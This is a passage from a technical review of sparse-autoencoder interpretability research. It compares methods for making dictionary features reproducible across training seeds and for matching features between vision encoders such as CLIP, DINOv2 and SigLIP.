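‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²)

The mean cosine between centroids would be zero without the average token, μ, which adds the same offset to every centroid. The mean cosine of 0.298 between DINOv2 centroids corresponds to a μ about 0.65 times as long as the part of each centroid that distinguishes it from the others. On Pythia the mean cosine was 0.362. Brzozowski and Chung removed this offset by subtracting μ before they ran the ablations in the table, so the offset does not explain those results.

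Besides missing the standardization step in the published code, Brzozowski and Chung object to part of the step itself. Standardizing subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The division treats individual coordinates as meaningful, but the choice of axes is arbitrary, at least in language models. Subtracting the mean is enough to correct the cosines.

Even if Fel and colleagues left their data uncentred, the offset could account for only a small part of their result. They report a stable rank of 5.89 for the relaxed archetypal dictionary. If all its directions have length one, as their definition of stability assumes, the average cosine between them can be at most 1/5.89, or 0.17. A common offset of that size is far too small to explain a stability of 0.927. The shared start is the more serious objection, and Brzozowski and Chung say their main conclusion doesn't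 depend on the offset.

### What the ablations leave open

The evidence against archetypal SAEs is narrow. The vision experiment covers one encoder and one class of images, and the language experiment covers one layer of one small model. Brzozowski and Chung took the number of features, the sparsity and the length of training from the published example and tried no other values. They acknowledge that the constraint might help in other settings and that longer training might change how the methods rank. They measured the training curves only on the language model, so it isn't known whether archetypal dictionaries of DINOv2 converge from random starts.

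Their SAEs also reconstructed DINOv2 much less well than those of Fel and colleagues, with an R² of 0.54 to 0.57 instead of about 0.89. The archetypal constraint lowered R² by 0.03 on DINOv2 and 0.16 on Pythia, whereas Fel and colleagues found almost no loss with the relaxed version. The two groups evidently worked under rather different conditions. Choi and colleagues wanted to include archetypal SAEs in their comparison across seeds, but left them out because they couldn't find settings that worked reliably.

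These gaps limit how far the ablation results generalise, but the original comparison was still unfair, because the archetypal runs shared a starting point while the other method's runs started at random. A fair test on the full ImageNet data would give each archetypal run its own centroids and random weights.

### Tying each feature's two directions together

Ordinary training lets a feature's row eᵢ in the matrix E vary separately from its direction dᵢ. *Aligned Training*, also by Brzozowski and Chung, describes a way to fix their inner product at one:

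eᵢ = qᵢ + (1 − qᵢ·dᵢ) dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖²

Here qᵢ is a free vector that training adjusts, and taking the dot product of both sides with dᵢ shows that eᵢ·dᵢ is always 1. This value is needed to reconstruct the simplest tokens exactly. If a token x is a positive multiple of a single direction d and no other feature is active, the SAE returns (e·x)d, which equals x only if e·d = 1.

In ordinary SAEs, the inner product of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors is often near one, but for a substantial group of features it is near zero. On Pythia, features with higher values were more likely to reappear in a larger SAE, with a correlation of 0.65. Fixing the value at one reduced the number of features that never activate to nearly zero. It also made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training, in a test with about 65,000 features on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. An older and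 stricter method, which makes the two vectors identical, also reduces inactive features but makes reconstruction worse.

The constraint removes only one degree of freedom per feature, so eᵢ can still vary in the other 2,303 dimensions of Gemma's token space. Brzozowski and Chung tested the constraint only on language models, so its effect on dictionaries of CLIP or DINOv2 is unknown.

### Stable directions with unstable codes

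Two SAEs could have the same dictionary and still disagree about which features are active. For example, if a dictionary contains four directions for which a + b = c + d, a token equal to a + b can be reconstructed perfectly from either a and b or c and d. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that such cases exist for whole SAEs. With some dictionaries, a second encoding rule can reconstruct the tokens just as well while choosing different features.

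Their remedy uses a condition from the theory of sparse signals:

(1 − ε)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖z‖²

This condition requires a code z and the vector it produces to have nearly the same length. It excludes the example above, because the coefficients 1, 1, −1 and −1 have a squared length of 4 but produce a + b − c − d, which is zero. No one can check every combination of features in a large dictionary, so the researchers add a penalty that covers only the features responding most strongly to each token. They also allow negative coefficients, so the dictionary doesn't need separate features for a direction and its opposite.

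Tests of the iSAE method used DINOv2 patches from ImageNet, with 4,096 features, 40 of them active per token. Overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching.

| Method | Mean matched cosine | Overlap of active features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| TopK with negative coefficients | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.846 | 0.585 |
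| iSAE with a five-step encoder | 0.807 | 0.356 |

With 40 active features in each run, an overlap of 0.519 means that two runs share about 27 features, and 0.585 means they share about 30. This gain is small, and it doesn't track the cosine similarity between directions. Allowing negative coefficients gave the most stable directions but hardly changed the overlap. The five-step encoder was the least repeatable, although it reconstructed the tokens most accurately.

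Choi and colleagues got a different result for iSAE. On DINOv2, its coefficients had an average correlation of only 0.44 between seeds, compared with 0.69 for TopK. The treatment of signs may partly explain this. If two runs learn the same direction with opposite signs, their coefficients have a correlation of −1 unless the researcher flips one, as Nelson and colleagues did. Choi and colleagues also report two different correlations for iSAE in the same CLIP setting, 0.37 in one table and 0.59 in another, so its score seems to depend heavily on how they calculated it.

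### Solving for each token's code

Choi and colleagues suspected that errors in the coefficients make dictionaries drift apart, so they dropped the matrix E altogether. In their method, consistent sparse dictionary learning (ConSDL), each training step starts by finding a code for every token in the batch. With the dictionary held fixed, an iterative solver looks for the non-negative coefficients that minimise

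½‖x − b − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The sparsity penalty keeps most coefficients at zero but also shrinks the others, so the program refits the coefficients of the selected features without it. The program then holds the coefficients fixed and updates the dictionary to improve the reconstruction, with an extra penalty on very similar directions that are active on the same token.

On CLIP with 12,288 features, the dictionary had over 5,500 near-duplicates without the penalty on similar directions and about one with it. Keeping that penalty but removing the second adjustment of the coefficients lowered the correlation between seeds from 0.66 to 0.49.

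The seeds in these experiments changed both the starting directions and the order of the data, so a shared start can't explain the agreement. These are the results for about 32 active features per token, with decoder cosine first and the correlation of coefficients second:

| Encoder and dictionary size | TopK | ConSDL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, 3,072 features | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.81 |
| CLIP, 12,288 features | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.56 |
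| DINOv2, 3,072 features | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| DINOv2, 12,288 features | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.75 / 0.66 |

ConSDL helps most with large dictionaries. On DINOv2 with 3,072 features, it does no better than TopK, and for either encoder a small TopK dictionary is more repeatable than a large ConSDL one. Learning fewer features is therefore the simplest remedy, although a small dictionary may leave out rare features in which encoders could differ.

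On artificial data, ConSDL's dictionaries agreed between seeds and also closely matched the true directions. Their mean cosine with those directions was at least 0.92 in all 16 settings, including the hardest, where TopK scored 0.36. However, the researchers built these data as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is exactly what the method assumes. Real tokens may not have that form, which Choi and colleagues suggest is one reason agreement is lower on real encoders.

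ConSDL's features are also about as useful as TopK's for recognising image classes. With the five most informative features per class from the largest dictionaries, ConSDL scored slightly higher than TopK on CLIP (0.55 against 0.53) and slightly lower on DINOv2 (0.50 against 0.53). ConSDL sometimes reconstructs less well. On CLIP with 12,288 features and about 64 active, its R² was 0.90 compared with 0.95 for TopK, so it left twice as much of the variance unexplained. At the largest dictionary size, training ConSDL takes about ten times as long per token as training TopK, and computing codes afterwards takes over twenty times as long.

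For a comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 with 12,288 features each and about 32 active, these correlations imply a maximum agreement of roughly 0.4 with TopK and 0.6 with ConSDL. Even with ConSDL, two encoders with identical features would probably fall well short of full agreement.

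## Whether matched features have the same effect in the encoder

Researchers also use features to edit an encoder, for example by removing a feature for printed text so that words in a picture no longer affect the output. If the effect of such an edit depends on which SAE the researcher trained, that effect is weak evidence about the encoder itself. Li therefore removed features and their matches from DINOv2 and SigLIP and compared the results.

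### The output test

Li starts with two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds and matches their features one-to-one by decoder cosine. The test then ablates a feature of one SAE and records the change δ in all the encoder's output tokens. Starting again from the unedited layer, it ablates the match, with the coefficients that the other SAE gives it, and records the change δ′. The output error is

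error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over all tokens of a set of images. The error is 0 if the two ablations do exactly the same thing and 1 if removing the match does nothing. A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as long as δ. A match with the right effect at half the strength just passes. If the changes point in different directions, no strength can bring the error below 1 − C², where C is the cosine between them, so a pair can pass only if its two changes are within 30 degrees of each other.

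Li ran the test in three settings, using the base versions of both encoders, which have twelve layers. Each setting had five SAEs trained with a penalty on coefficients. Their seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so a shared start can't explain any agreement. Li drew 128 features from each SAE and matched each one with a feature in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. Li used 4,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to train the SAEs, another 500 to develop predictions of the outcome, and another 500 to score the test.

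| Setting | Dictionary size | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

The counts hardly changed on 500 new images, where 316, 1,045 and 1,783 pairs passed. They were also similar when Li compared only the single vector that each encoder produces for a whole image, with 13% to 69% of pairs passing.

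Li had developed the test on DINOv2 layer 11 with a dictionary of 6,144 features. There, 41% of pairs passed, the same share as for SigLIP at that layer and dictionary size. Halving the dictionary raised the share to 70%, which fits the earlier finding that smaller dictionaries are more reproducible.

The passes are concentrated in certain features. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 features pass in all four other SAEs, and they account for 200 of the 304 passes. If each pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, fewer than one feature would be expected to pass in all four. In the other two settings, features that pass in every other SAE account for about 80% of the passes. A feature that reappears with one other seed is therefore likely to reappear with the rest.

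### Why similar directions are not enough

The same error can be calculated at the edited layer, before the later layers run. On a given token, the original feature adds zd and its match adds z′d′, where z and z′ are the coefficients and both directions have length one. The squared difference is

‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z′² + z² − 2zz′(d·d′)

Summing over tokens and dividing by Σz² gives the formula introduced earlier:

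layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

As before, c is the decoder cosine, ρ the cosine between the coefficients and r the ratio of their lengths. If r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.90, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.855 = 0.29, so the pair fails at the layer even though its decoder directions are only 18 degrees apart. If c rises to 0.98 and ρ to 0.95, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.931 = 0.14, and the pair passes.

For given c and ρ, the error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². A pair can therefore pass at the layer only if cρ is at least 0.87. By this standard, the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used for shared features looks lenient. At a decoder cosine of 0.7, the layer error is at least 0.51, even if the coefficients match perfectly. Such a feature may well respond to the same thing in both SAEs, but ablating it would not have the same effect.

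Li's results show how often this matters. In the three settings, no pair passed the output test unless its decoder cosine and the cosine between its encoder rows were both above 0.7. But many pairs above that threshold failed:

| Setting | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of these, fail the output test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
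| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

### Controls

Li repeated the test on SAEs trained with their directions fixed at random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. In another control, Li kept the original trained SAEs but paired each feature with a different feature's match. None of these 1,536 pairs per setting passed, whereas 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 correctly matched pairs for the same features passed in the three settings.

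These controls confirm that the test rejects unrelated features, but they are easy to outperform. The best random match is expected to have a cosine of about 0.15, at which the layer error is at least 0.98, so it has almost no chance of passing whatever its coefficients.

In a third, more demanding control, Li trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real tokens, so their directions could reflect that covariance but not any finer structure in the data. Of 2,560 pairs, none passed for SigLIP and one passed for DINOv2 layer 11 with the smaller dictionary. Li did not train these SAEs for DINOv2 layer 6. In the two settings tested, token covariance alone doesn't explain why ablations carry over.

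### Combining several features

One-to-one matching would miss a feature that another SAE has split into several parts. To look for such cases, Li used a greedy search that summed at most eight whole features from the other SAE, adding at each step the one that brought the sum closest to the original feature's contribution at the layer. Li also used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to fit a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE.

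Neither method helped much with weak matches, those with a cosine of 0.7 or less for either the decoder directions or the encoder rows. Of the 2,048 weak matches at DINOv2 layer 6, the greedy search made none pass and the regression made two pass. The figures were 0 and 4 of 1,222 for SigLIP, and 5 and 11 of 544 for DINOv2 layer 11 with the smaller dictionary. For most weak matches, the greedy search found no feature that reduced the error.

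If seeds mainly differed because one SAE had split another's features into clean parts, adding the parts together should have rescued many more pairs. But the search can't detect the opposite case, where the original feature is part of a broader feature in the other SAE. Subtracting the broader feature would remove too much, and scaling it down would still leave it active on the wrong tokens.

This is compatible with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features in language models occupy subspaces that recur across seeds, because their result concerns directions. A set of features can span the right direction even if no fixed combination of their coefficients is active on the right tokens, and an ablation requires both the right direction and activity on the right tokens.

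Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing many unstable features from GPT-2 only slightly worsened its next-word predictions. Li's percentages give every sampled feature equal weight, however small its effect. If vision encoders resemble GPT-2 in this respect, the features that carry over may account for more of the encoder's behaviour than their number suggests. Li's data provide some evidence for this. For each of the five SAEs at DINOv2 layer 6, the features that passed in all the other SAEs reconstructed more of the layer's variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. The result was less consistent at layer 11.

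### Predicting the result without running the encoder

The output test is slow because it runs every ablation through the later layers. At DINOv2 layer 6, it took about 1.08 seconds per pair, compared with 0.01 seconds for the layer error once the layer's tokens were available. Li compared two faster rules for predicting whether a pair passes the test. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the cosine between encoder rows is at least 0.71, thresholds that Li fitted in the development setting. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25.

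| Wrong predictions out of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |

Most of the cosine rule's mistakes were pairs that it predicted would fail but that passed. The layer rule was also more accurate on new images and on a second sample of 128 features per SAE.

The later layers can still enlarge or shrink a difference. One pair at DINOv2 layer 11 had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images Li had not used before. Another pair, at layer 6, had a layer error of 0.327 but an output error of 0.238. The layer rule is therefore good enough for screening thousands of pairs, but a researcher who depends on one particular edit should still run the output test.

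### How far the results reach

Li's SAEs had little training data. Their 4,000 images provide about a million DINOv2 tokens, which training reused roughly 80 times, whereas Fel and colleagues had about 250 times as many. More data might raise the share of pairs that pass. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's definition, 2% of features were shared with the reference after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that Li's SAEs had enough data.

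*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that longer training makes features' directions more similar, while agreement in their activity and effects lags behind. Li's small dataset could have inflated the results, since all five SAEs in a setting trained on the same images and may have learned some of the same peculiarities from them.

The codes at DINOv2 layer 6 were also unusually dense, with an average of 552 active features per token, compared with 223 for SigLIP and 76 for DINOv2 layer 11 with the smaller dictionary. Most of the vision SAEs discussed so far had between 32 and 128. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with more active features agree less between seeds, so density may partly explain why only 12% of pairs passed at layer 6. Depth could also matter, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that features in GPT-2 generally become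 more stable in later layers. Li's settings don't separate the effects of density and depth.

Li chose the pass mark of 0.25 before measuring the three settings. Their order by pass rate is the same with a stricter mark of 0.1 (7.5%, 34% and 61%) and a looser one of 0.5 (16%, 46% and 75%). Li added the layer rule, the control with exchanged matches and several other analyses after seeing the main results, and labels them as later additions. Of the comparisons planned in advance, only the one between matched pairs and controls gave a clear answer. Li had also planned to test whether features that pass keep their meaning, by naming each one after the COCO object it responds to most. More than nine in ten features had no clear object, so whether passing features keep their meaning is unknown.

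### What a test across two encoders would need

All of these comparisons are between SAEs trained on the same layer of the same encoder. To compare two encoders, a researcher would have to match features by their coefficients instead of their directions. One of Li's later analyses gives some evidence that this could work. On new images, a rule based only on the cosine between coefficients made 41, 57 and 45 wrong predictions, compared with 65, 56 and 81 for the cosine rule. But Li had already matched these features by direction. Matching only by coefficients could pair features that are active together but have quite different effects, such as features for boats and water.

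The researcher would also have to make the two encoders' outputs comparable. One way is to train a classifier on each encoder with the same labels, ablate the matched features, and compare the changes in the class scores. This would miss any effect that doesn't matter for those labels. Another way is to fit a map from one encoder's output to the other's and apply it to the changes caused by ablation. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post about language models, describes SAEs that failed on a network trained from a different seed but worked after a rotation aligned the two networks' activations. The researcher would have to fit the map without using the ablations under test, since a flexible map could otherwise create the agreement the researcher is trying to measure.

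As with other comparisons across encoders, the result would also need a ceiling measured between seeds within each encoder. The researcher would have to use the same classifiers or map for this ceiling, because that choice could change how many pairs pass.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing work. It uses simple classifiers to test whether interventions on features carry over between DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. However, it reports scores for whole dictionaries, not an error for each matched pair, and most of its dictionaries had an extra training objective that pushed the encoders' features to agree.

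## Comparing separately trained dictionaries across encoders

To compare two encoders through separately trained dictionaries, researchers run the same images through both encoders, pair the resulting vectors so that each pair describes the same part of an image, and measure how well the features match. The choices made at each step can make the features seem more or less similar than they are. Most of the comparisons below use single neurons or concepts from matrix factorization instead of SAE features, but they involve the same choices.

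### Lining up the patches

Encoders differ in patch size and input resolution, so their patch grids may not match. Researchers usually treat a feature's coefficients as a small map of the image, with one value per patch, and resample one encoder's maps to the other's grid. The standard method is bilinear interpolation, which sets each new value to a weighted average of the nearest old ones. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, enlarged the smaller map in this way, whereas Thasarathan and colleagues shrank the larger one.

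Interpolation can lower the measured agreement for small objects. For example, an encoder with 16-pixel patches divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid, while DINOv2 divides it into a 16 × 16 grid. A small object that occupies pixels 48 to 56 in both directions fits inside a single patch of either encoder. If each encoder has a feature with a coefficient of 1 on that patch and 0 elsewhere, enlarging the 14 × 14 map to 16 × 16 spreads its one active value equally over four cells, at about 0.32 each, while DINOv2's feature is active in only one of the four. The cosine between the two maps is then 0.5, although both features respond to the same object. At most positions the cosine falls less, and for an object that covers many patches the maps differ only at the object's edges.

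RSVC, the method of *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, cuts each image into 16 evenly spaced crops of 64 by 64 pixels, enlarges each crop to full size, and passes it through both encoders as a separate image. Each crop gives one vector per encoder, so there are no grids to align, but features that depend on a patch's surroundings may disappear. Comparing one vector per whole image is even simpler, but it confuses things that tend to appear together.

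### Correlating codes or predicting them

Once the patches are aligned, the simplest measure is the correlation between two features' coefficients. This correlation can be low even when both encoders carry the same information. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, who developed RSVC, give the example of one dictionary that has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout and another that has a separate concept for each. If ears and snouts vary independently and equally strongly, the combined concept has a correlation of 0.71 with each separate one. An encoder can also have a feature that its dictionary lacks, in the part of the tokens that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

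Regression avoids both problems by using only one dictionary at a time. It predicts the coefficients of an encoder 2 feature from the full activations of encoder 1. Kondapaneni and colleagues applied both measures to the same concepts and found that most scored higher with regression than with correlation. They treat correlation as a noisy lower bound.

The drawback of regression is that it can find information that encoder 1 doesn't hold as a single feature. Suppose encoder 1 has one feature for red and another for round, and encoder 2 has a single feature whose coefficient is the sum of theirs. A regression on encoder 1 reproduces that feature perfectly by adding the red and round coefficients. Something similar happened when Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted a volleyball concept of a ResNet-50 from a smaller ResNet-18. The concept responded to players in action, especially hands and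 arms near the net. The regression approximated it by combining neurons that responded to different parts of such scenes. Among the neurons that contributed most, one responded to nets and balls high in the air, one to athletes in indoor gyms, and one to close-ups of nets with hands or arms in the frame.

Regression scores also depend on the direction of the comparison. If encoder A represents everything encoder B does and more, A's features can predict all of B's, but B's can predict only some of A's. Correlation is symmetric, so it cannot detect this difference.

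### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* is the forerunner of these comparisons. It covers eight networks, five of them encoders: a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP's ResNet50, two versions of DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), and MAE, a ViT trained to fill in hidden patches. The other three generate images. The researchers produced about 1,600 images with a generator, passed them through the encoders, and correlated every unit of the generator with every unit of each encoder across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. Encoders shared a "Rosetta neuron" if their units matched the same generator unit.

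After the researchers grouped near-duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, these concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone. Because the researchers included a generator, they could show what a shared neuron responds to by searching for generated images that activate it. One neuron that might have stood for hats turned out to respond to the colour red.

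This was good evidence that some units recur across very different kinds of training, but it reveals little about how much two encoders share. The list omits any feature that the generator does not represent in a single unit, and *Rosetta Neurons* gives no overall similarity score. Some matches may also reflect context. In one picture of a dog whose tongue was not visible, the matched units of a generator and DINO were both active where the tongue would normally be. *Rosetta Neurons* did not compare two training runs of the same encoder, so it is unclear whether an unmatched neuron was specific to one kind of training or just to one run.

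Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, took up some of these questions. They matched image generators based on diffusion with DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and Pixio, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The encoders ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The neurons here were units inside each layer's feed-forward network, and a pair counted only if each neuron was the other's single best match over 50,000 generated images. The number of shared neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N as

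R = cN^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, an encoder with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by 60%. As a check, the researchers shuffled the positions for one network of each pair, which left only about 20 to 100 matches. Untrained networks also gave few matches.

Their explanation relies on superposition. They rank features by importance, with the feature of rank r worth r^(−β), where β is above 1. Each feature can have a neuron to itself to a greater or lesser degree sᵣ, and the network chooses these degrees to maximise

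Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

Because of the logarithm, isolating a feature brings diminishing returns. The best solution is sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features more important than a cutoff rank r₀, and zero for the rest. Substituting this into the budget shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N. If two networks agree only on neurons dominated by one feature, the number of shared neurons also grows as N^(1/β), and the observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. The remaining neurons mix features differently in each network.

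The model makes simplifying assumptions, but one of its predictions matched the results. In larger OpenCLIP models, GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of the shared neurons, and a smaller share of the others, to respond to a single visual feature. If this account is right, matching neurons misses most of what large encoders have in common, which is another reason to compare dictionary features instead. However, matching neurons requires no extra training and no choice of dictionary.

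Dravid and colleagues compared seeds only in language models, where copies of the same model trained with different seeds shared few neurons. Two copies of the smallest Pythia model shared 517 of their 3,072 neurons, or 17%. Two copies of the largest model in that test shared 5,178 of 98,304, or 5%. A small shared fraction between CLIP and DINOv2 would therefore not by itself show that their different training matters.

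### How RSVC compares concepts

RSVC replaces neurons with concepts extracted separately for each class. For encoder 1 and the class "barbell", for example, it takes images that the encoder's classifier labels as barbells, cuts them into crops, and collects the activations in a table A₁ with one row per crop. It then approximates the table as

A₁ ≈ U₁W₁

where W₁ contains ten directions and U₁ their non-negative coefficients. For ResNets, whose activations are never negative, the method is NMF, and for ViTs it is semi-NMF, which allows negative values in the directions. The same steps give U₂ and W₂ for encoder 2. Because the two classifiers may disagree about which images show barbells, RSVC combines both sets of images and recalculates all coefficients on the combined set.

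To find out whether encoder 2 has the information in encoder 1's concepts, RSVC looks for the weights V that minimise

(1/n) Σ (A₂V − U₁)² + 0.1 Σ|V|

The second term pushes most weights to zero, so each prediction relies on few neurons. RSVC fits five such regressions on different subsets of the training images, averages their weights, and applies the averages to held-out images. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual coefficients.

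Even an encoder's own activations don't predict its concepts perfectly this way, partly because the factorization loses information. RSVC therefore also predicts U₁ from A₁ to get a same-model baseline for each concept. In the experiments, these baselines were clearly higher than the scores between encoders, so the regression itself was not the main reason the latter were lower.

The replacement test then checks whether a poor prediction affects the encoder's output. It takes U₁, replaces the coefficients of one concept with those predicted from encoder 2, rebuilds the activations by multiplying by W₁, and passes them to encoder 1's classifier. A parallel run uses the coefficients predicted from encoder 1 itself. RSVC compares the two runs by the distance between their activations, the difference between their class probabilities, and how often their predicted classes match. Using the parallel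 run as the reference removes errors caused by the regression alone.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method on a difference they had created. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs, some with a small pink square added. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eider ducks and nowhere else, so it helped identify them. For the second, it appeared at random on half of all pictures and was useless. When RSVC predicted the first network's concepts from the second network, the pink-square concept scored about zero, while two other eider concepts scored high. The method can evidently detect a missing concept when one encoder has learned to ignore it.

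### Results for four pairs of encoders

In their main experiments, Kondapaneni and colleagues compared four pairs of networks at the layer before the classifier. For each pair, they also looked at individual concepts that one network had and the other predicted poorly.

| Pair | Accuracy | Example of a poorly predicted concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% on ImageNet | ResNet-50: a rugby ball together with the player's arms |
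| ViT-Small and ViT-Large | 81.3% and 85.8% on ImageNet | ViT-Large: whales floating level at the surface |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-Small | 79.8% and 81.3% on ImageNet | ResNet-50: hands lifting a barbell |
| DINO and MAE | 71.2% each on NABirds | DINO: the tail of a blue jay |

In all four comparisons, most concepts scored above 0.6. Every pair except DINO and MAE also had concepts with low or medium similarity that contributed substantially to the classifier's decisions. For the barbell concept, which scored low, the prediction from ViT-Small was too high for weight plates and other gym equipment and too low for pictures with hands and people. ViT-Small clearly carried information about gyms, but apparently not in a form that let a weighted sum pick out hands lifting weights.

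In the replacement test, lower similarity led to larger changes in the activations for all concepts, but it changed the class probabilities only if the concept was important to the decision. Many concepts specific to one network therefore have little influence on its predictions, at least for the class they came from.

DINO and MAE are the most relevant pair for studying how training affects features, since both are base-size ViTs trained on ImageNet without labels but with different objectives. Their average similarity was 0.80 in both directions. But Kondapaneni and colleagues had first fine-tuned both encoders on NABirds, a collection of labelled bird photographs. Training two encoders to make the same distinctions probably makes their features more alike, so 0.80 may overstate how similar the original encoders are.

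Repeating the fine-tuning with another seed again gave a similarity of 0.80 between DINO and MAE. Two copies of DINO fine-tuned with different seeds scored 0.89. So 0.11 of the 0.20 shortfall from a perfect score appears even when the training method is the same, and the difference in method accounts for the other 0.09 or so. The 0.89 score reflects only the effect of the fine-tuning seed, because both copies started from the same pretrained DINO. Two versions of DINO trained from scratch might agree less.

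A smaller experiment did vary the seed from the beginning, and the seed mattered much less than the training images. Two ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on NABirds had highly similar concepts. Leaving out waterbirds, which make up 169 of the classes, added only a few dissimilar concepts. Including car photographs added many more, and pretraining on ImageNet had the largest effect.

RSVC extracts only ten concepts per class, and they are much coarser than SAE features. When Kondapaneni and colleagues doubled the number to 20, the share of dissimilar concepts rose. This resembles the lower agreement between seeds in larger SAE dictionaries, so high average similarity at ten concepts per class doesn't carry over to a dictionary with thousands of features.

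Similarity also depends on the layer. By the faster correlation measure, it was highest in the early layers of every pair, fell with depth, and rose slightly towards the end. DINO's first three layers resembled MAE's first eight, so layers at the same depth were not always the best match. Comparing layer 6 in both encoders, for example, could therefore show a difference only because the same feature appears at different depths.

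### What CLIP's dictionary contains and DINOv2's lacks

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, compared CLIP and DINOv2 by training an SAE on each encoder. Each SAE had a dictionary of 24,576 features and was trained with a penalty on the coefficients, using about 100 million patch tokens from layer 11 of 12 on ImageNet images. They then looked for features in CLIP's dictionary that seemed to represent abstract or cultural ideas, and searched DINOv2's dictionary for the closest equivalents.

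One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Other CLIP features responded to symbols of Germany, such as the Brandenburg Gate, and to symbols of the United States. Another responded to crashes, including car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon collisions. The closest DINOv2 feature responded to only some of these pictures, and the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly did not show crashes.

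Stevens and colleagues conclude that captions teach CLIP to group things that look different but mean the same, an ability they say DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, since people who write captions name countries and accidents, and nothing in DINOv2's training rewards grouping a flag with a pavement. But a few hand-picked examples are weak evidence. They started from interesting CLIP features and looked for matches in DINOv2, which would make CLIP's dictionary seem richer even if each dictionary had the same number of features missing from the other. They didn't report a matching score or how many features they examined, and they chose the sparsity and learning rate by looking at the resulting features.

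Each encoder also had only one SAE. Only about a third of the features in Choi and colleagues' CLIP dictionaries of this type recurred across seeds, and the dictionaries here were twice as large. A second CLIP dictionary might lack the Brazil feature, and a second DINOv2 dictionary might contain one. Stevens and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 spreads crashes over several features, such as one for crumpled metal. The dictionaries would then be organised differently, but DINOv2 could still encode the information about crashes.

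Two experiments would make the comparison much stronger. Training both SAEs with several seeds would show whether the Brazil feature is consistently present for CLIP and absent for DINOv2. Predicting the feature's coefficients from DINOv2's full activations, as in RSVC, would show whether DINOv2 encodes the information linearly at all. Even then, captions might not be the cause of the difference, because the encoders also learned from different images.

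The labels also need testing, because a feature's strongest examples don't show everything that activates it. Chiaburu and colleagues describe a stricter check. A language model proposes an explanation from captions of five strongly activating images, then uses it to predict the feature's activity on five other strongly activating images and five random ones. Stevens and colleagues ran causal tests, but on other features and within one encoder at a time. For instance, suppressing a feature for blue feathers in CLIP changed a classifier's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. This supports the feather feature's label but doesn't show whether DINOv2 has a feature for Brazil.

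### Dimensions that recur across 162 models

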